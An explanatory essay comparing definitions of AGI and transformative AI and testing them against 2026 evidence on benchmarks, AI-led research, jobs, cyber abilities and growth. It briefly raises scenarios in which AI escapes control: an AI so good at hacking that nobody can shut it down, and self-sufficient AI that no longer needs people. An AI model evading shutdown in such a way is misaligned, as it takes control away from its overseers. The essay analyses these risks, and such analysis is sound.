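Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed measuring impact instead. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI and said the real benchmark would be economic growth of around 10%. Like other measures of AI's actual effects, this one is hard for a company to claim prematurely, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether a new model is safe to release.

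Toner recommends naming a specific ability and the specific change it would lead to. AI that fully automates AI research could lead to a very rapid increase in AI's abilities, known as an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as people could lead to massive and permanent job losses. "Self-sufficient AI" would no longer need people to provide its energy and chips, so it could do without people. Each example pairs an ability with a consequence, so a critic can accept one and dispute the other. Someone might agree, for example, that AI will soon do all AI research but argue that a chip shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion.

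For people who expect radical change, she also suggests milestones for AI's effect, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She prefers energy to economic statistics because some people who have thought most about such changes believe the statistics may miss them. This milestone would be easy to recognise, since three years at that rate would multiply energy output by a thousand. But long before energy output grew that fast, AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

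AISafety.info describes another approach, Richard Ngo's "t-AGI" framework, which keeps the term "AGI" but adds *t*, the time a person would need for a task. A "1-second AGI" can do most tasks that take a person a second, such as recognising an object, while a "1-month AGI" can do tasks such as developing a new app. Adding the time makes it harder for two speakers to use the same word for very different systems, but it does not specify a system's social impact.

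Toner accepts "superintelligence" when someone just wants a word for AI far beyond today's, because current systems are not yet close enough for the term's vagueness to matter. That advice became outdated quickly, because US federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind.

### How much harm does the confusion do?

One argument that confusing the terms does little harm is that AGI and transformation may arrive at nearly the same time, since cheap AI that could do nearly all valuable work would plausibly change society a great deal. If they did, someone who used one name for both would still know when to prepare, despite getting the definitions wrong. The essay contest whose entrants debated "transformative AGI" combined the terms on purpose. A government deciding whether to fund any research on advanced AI could reach the same decision using either term.

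Toner similarly concedes that "AGI" pointed people in roughly the right direction when AI was far from meeting any of the term's rival definitions. But AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning very good at some things and poor at others, so it could meet one definition long before it meets the next. If it had improved smoothly, from the level of a preschool child to that of a high-school student and then someone with a PhD, it might have met all the definitions within a short time. By 2026 some serious people were claiming that AGI had arrived and others that it was at least a decade away.

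Her argument applies even more strongly to AGI and transformative AI. Different definitions of AGI at least concern the same systems, whereas whether those systems are transformative also depends on prices, laws and customers. A jagged system might transform one science while failing at ordinary office work, or pass a broad set of tests but fail at the one task an industry needs. The claim that AGI and transformative AI will arrive together is therefore a forecast. It might come true, but people cannot test it if they use one word for both events.

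A simple calculation shows how confusing the two terms affects a debate. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI within ten years, and Ben thinks the chance is 10%. They agree that AGI would have a 50% chance of transforming society in that time, and that AI short of AGI would have a 10% chance.

| | Chance of AGI | Transformation with AGI | Transformation without AGI | Total chance of transformation |
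|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% × 50% = 30% | 40% × 10% = 4% | 34% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 90% × 10% = 9% | 14% |

If Ana and Ben treat AGI and transformation as the same thing, they will think their estimates of the chance of transformation differ by 50 percentage points, when their own assumptions put them only 20 points apart. Measured against those assumptions, Ana will overestimate the chance by 26 points and Ben will underestimate it by 4. Most of the chance Ben assigns to transformation comes from AI that he would not call AGI, so he could be right that AGI is far away and still have reason to prepare.

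Ana mistakes a result about an AI system's ability for a forecast of social change. TIME's reporters watched 16 of OpenAI's AI agents divide up a research-level mathematics problem, solve different parts and assemble a possible proof. If the proof is correct, it is good evidence that the system can do advanced mathematics. Predicting a change in society from it would require at least three more steps: showing that the system is equally good at other work that matters, that people will use it widely at its actual price, and that nothing else will hold the economy back. Altman himself warned against skipping the last two in his 2024 remark about inertia.

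Ben wrongly assumes that without AGI, AI will have no large effects. OpenAI rejected this idea in the charter that made its definition of AGI famous, writing that it expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI". AISafety.info notes that an AI could also be uncontrollable without being AGI if, for instance, it was so good at hacking that nobody could shut it down.

Safety promises that depend on AGI can share Ben's blind spot. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Like a law triggered by AGI, this promise would not cover a dangerous but narrow system. It would also be hard to apply to a general system. If a rival were as close to AGI as OpenAI's leaders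 now say OpenAI is, the promise might already apply, but people who disagree about what AGI means could not agree on whether it did.

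## Do the AI systems of 2026 meet either definition?

By September 2026, several AI industry leaders were saying that AGI had arrived or was about to. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Huang had a commercial interest in the claim because OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

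OpenAI was more careful. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim AGI. They do claim that Astra reached the top of a test called ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%.

### Two scores on one test

The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test therefore measures how many actions an agent needs as well as whether it succeeds. About 500 members of the public played the games for comparison, and people can solve all of them.

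ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results, each from a different harness (the software that connects a model to a test).

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes it chooses to write | Its own hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed |
| What the harness is for | Comparing models from different developers on equal terms | Showing what a model can do with its developer's memory features |
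| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |
| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. The argument has some force because a person playing a game remembers what they have just tried. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

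TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. Much of the early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that same harness, which is still a very large rise for two models released within months of each other.

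The comparison with people is harder to dismiss. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than machines. It calls the result meaningful progress but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

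The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, took a similar view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the system impressive but expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and thinks it will do best where somebody can check the answer. He wrote this on the day of the launch, so it was a prediction. He later objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

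Marcus's definition is a list of ten criteria that he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and he thinks Astra may meet one or two of them. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, a Spanish-language report, rightly describes the list as a proposal and not an accepted standard. Still, the list gives readers something to check Astra against, which Huang's announcement does not.

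### Longer tasks and office work

Games that a person can finish in a few minutes reveal little about whether a model can do work that takes days. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a better measure. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks that take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours.

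"At least" is there because METR had almost run out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (2026) explains that long tasks are expensive to build and validate, so the latest estimates are especially noisy and could be too high or too low. The tasks are also mostly technical problems with clear criteria for success. In its January 2026 study of how people use Claude, Anthropic found that the model's success rate fell as tasks grew longer, so a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a model is reliable over a working week.

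OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", and some newer tests come closer to measuring such work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a whole sequence of office steps. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% on AutomationBench and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 51.4%, according to figures from Anthropic in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That is fast progress for two months, but the best model in that comparison still failed almost half the time, so an employer could hardly leave it unsupervised.

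Newer models don't improve at everything, either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged it more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways (*AI #197*, 2026).

### Can AI do research unaided?

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI has three alternative descriptions, one of which requires AI that could, without human help, do everything scientists need to do to develop a world-changing technology. The most detailed evidence on whether the systems of 2026 meet this description comes from AI research, because AI companies can observe their own staff.

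In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale that Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with nobody involved. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

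The 26% is therefore a share of supervised work, and it doesn't show how much faster or better the research became. Anthropic derived it from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries a risk.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying the speed of progress. It concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If that estimate is right, Anthropic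 would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

The estimate is uncertain. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the test scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster.

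Staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls. Those using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if every answer were accurate, the company as a whole would not necessarily be 12 times as productive, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a colleague to review the results.

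METR's interviewees said that AI still served mainly as an assistant in research, which falls short of "unaided". An independent test had a similar result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. The test covered only two cases, and developers have since released stronger models.

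Mathematics is where AI has come closest to doing the work of a leading scientist. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes the news site Ars Technica's assessment that the proof "seems to be solid", though its implications are unclear. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, so the forecasters who gave AI little chance of solving one by 2040 may have been far too cautious. However, the result might not count as AI solving the problem, because a mathematician worked with Claude to find the proof. A proof is also not a technology, and mathematicians can test one without a laboratory.

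### Jobs and wages

AI would also be transformative by Karnofsky's definition if it could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up the majority of jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of all wages. AI cannot yet meet the condition about jobs, because so much of the world's work is farming, building, cooking, driving and caring for people. Robots are improving, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but sorting parts is a small piece of a factory job.

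The result is closer when measured by wages. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of US GDP. If all wages make up about 60% of GDP, cognitive work earns roughly 55% of wages. AI would then have to do about nine-tenths of cognitive work to account for more than half of US wages, and more in poorer countries, where physical work earns a larger share. Current systems fail almost half of a set of office workflows, so they are not close to doing nine-tenths of cognitive work.

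AI systems still need a lot of human help, even at Anthropic. An internal study the company published in October 2026 found that by August, agents directed by staff were running for six times as many hours as the staff themselves worked. But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

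AI could still affect employment, because it can reduce the demand for workers without being able to replace any of them completely. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026. At that pace, half would be using it in four to five years. "Using" AI could mean anything from having one subscription to reorganising the company, so 22% is an upper limit on the share of firms that AI has changed.

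AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. A model with bottlenecks predicts this pattern, because writing code became much easier but deciding what to build, testing it and finding users did not.

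Studies of AI's effect on employment have found different results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they saw no widespread displacement. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of Danish workers to official pay records and found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The two results are compatible if employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners but keep existing staff on the same pay and hours. The Danish data are also older, from before AI agents could work for hours at a time.

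Evidence from companies that use AI heavily fits that explanation. At Anthropic, the share of new technical hires who were beginners fell from 27% in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, even as the technical teams grew. But this was not an experiment, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The company was expanding and reorganising at the same time, so AI may be only part of the cause.

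Anthropic also interviewed 58 of its customers. Only two said employees had lost their jobs to automation, but about two-thirds said they had cut hiring because of AI, while ten had hired more, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese report on the study. Customers of an AI company are not typical employers, and their answers can't show what happened to people who were never hired.

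### Surveillance and weapons

Karnofsky's remaining description covers an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of a transition. The best public evidence in 2026 concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, meaning it can find previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. In testing, Astra found and exploited two such flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Google's browser. OpenAI gives only vetted users access to its most dangerous abilities. A later model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and OpenAI restricted access to it to approved security customers.

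Cyberattacks matter here because they can have effects without wide adoption of AI. Somebody can use an AI system to attack a hospital that never chose to buy one. The same abilities help defenders, who can repair a flaw once they know about it, so the balance between attack and defence is hard to predict. So far the result has been a series of serious incidents and repairs, far short of the change brought by farming or industry.

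Surveillance is harder to assess, since governments have little reason to reveal how well their systems work. People would notice a transition as large as the industrial revolution in how they lived and who ruled them, but its early stages could stay secret. A government might already have a system that will make its rule permanent, and neither its citizens nor foreign researchers could confirm it.

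### Productivity and growth

Numerical definitions of transformative AI require much faster growth than the current rate. Cotra's threshold is about 30% a year, while the world economy is still growing at roughly 3%. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require total factor productivity (TFP) to grow at three to five times its historical rate. Syverson considers an acceleration by a factor of about 1.5, in a broader measure of productivity, and AI may be responsible for only some of it.

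Low growth alone doesn't show that today's AI falls short of Cotra's definition, because the definition assumes that AI is used wherever it is profitable, and most firms don't use it yet. But growth of 30% a year would make the economy almost 14 times as large within a decade. In Jones and Tonetti's calculations, even AI that did *all* cognitive work would raise GDP by only 18% at the low end and a little more than threefold at the high end. Faster invention could add to that, but AI that does only part of cognitive work and needs supervision is unlikely to meet Cotra's definition, however widely people use it.

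### AI as a normal technology

These modest figures are consistent with the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through many separate decisions. They distinguish between better AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the spread of those products through the economy, which all move at different paces. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around it, and hospitals adopt new tools slowly because mistakes can kill patients.

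No level of ability would therefore bring the effects all at once. In a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a laboratory built an AGI tomorrow, the world would look much the same the day after, and firms would begin the long work of finding uses for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", but they allow that its effect could be as large as electricity's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call an effect of that size "transformative", so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that label at the middle of the three levels. They reject the idea that AI will escape the usual delays. The study of software releases supports them, since the software industry took up AI early and has few legal barriers, yet its finished output still rose much less than its activity.

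The best reply is that AI that automates research could shorten the delay by producing systems sooner that are cheaper to run and easier for firms to adopt. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this.

Part of the recent acceleration has causes other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. METR likewise thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. A new method can speed up progress for a while without starting a cycle in which each model helps build the next one sooner.

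The reply has to show that AI would speed up adoption as well as research. Suppose a technology takes 10 years to develop and another 20 to spread. Doubling the speed of research would cut the total from 30 years to 25, and even instant research would leave 20. To cut the total to 10 years with research at double speed, AI would also have to reduce adoption from 20 years to five. METR's finding is evidence only about development, and only for one company and one kind of task. Nobody has comparable evidence about adoption, and its slow growth among US firms gives no sign yet that it is taking less time.

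### The verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to the evidence up to early December 2026. For definitions based only on potential, the verdict is partly a forecast.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AGI: matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks | Brockman and Huang say it is here or nearly so, while Marcus says Astra falls short; abilities remain uneven | Disputed |
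| AGI, ARC Prize: acquires any skill as efficiently as a person | 62.7% under standard conditions, 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, on games with fixed rules | Not met |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter: autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Best models complete about half of one set of office workflows; little physical work | Not met |
| TAI, Karnofsky: research | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research, none of it fully autonomously | Not met |
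| TAI, Karnofsky: jobs or wages | Agents spend most of their time waiting for people; most physical work is beyond them | Not met |
| TAI, Karnofsky: surveillance or weapons | Strong cyber abilities, no visible transition, much secrecy | Cannot yet be told |
| TAI, if society must already have changed as much as it did with farming or industry | 22% of US firms use AI; effects on jobs are small or limited to young workers | Not met |
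| TAI, if such a change need only be assured | Faster AI research, with no evidence on whether adoption will speed up | Cannot yet be told |
| TAI, Cotra: tenfold growth if used wherever profitable | World growth of about 3%; AI does only part of cognitive work | Not met |
| TAI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues: TFP growth at three to five times its historical rate | A rise in productivity growth of about half, with AI's share unknown | Not met |
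| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level: potential for a change like electricity's | Narayanan and Kapoor expect one over decades; current products have raised finished output much less than activity | Disputed |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level: potential to change one domain irreversibly | In May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic adopted, and firms are hiring fewer beginners | Met, for software |
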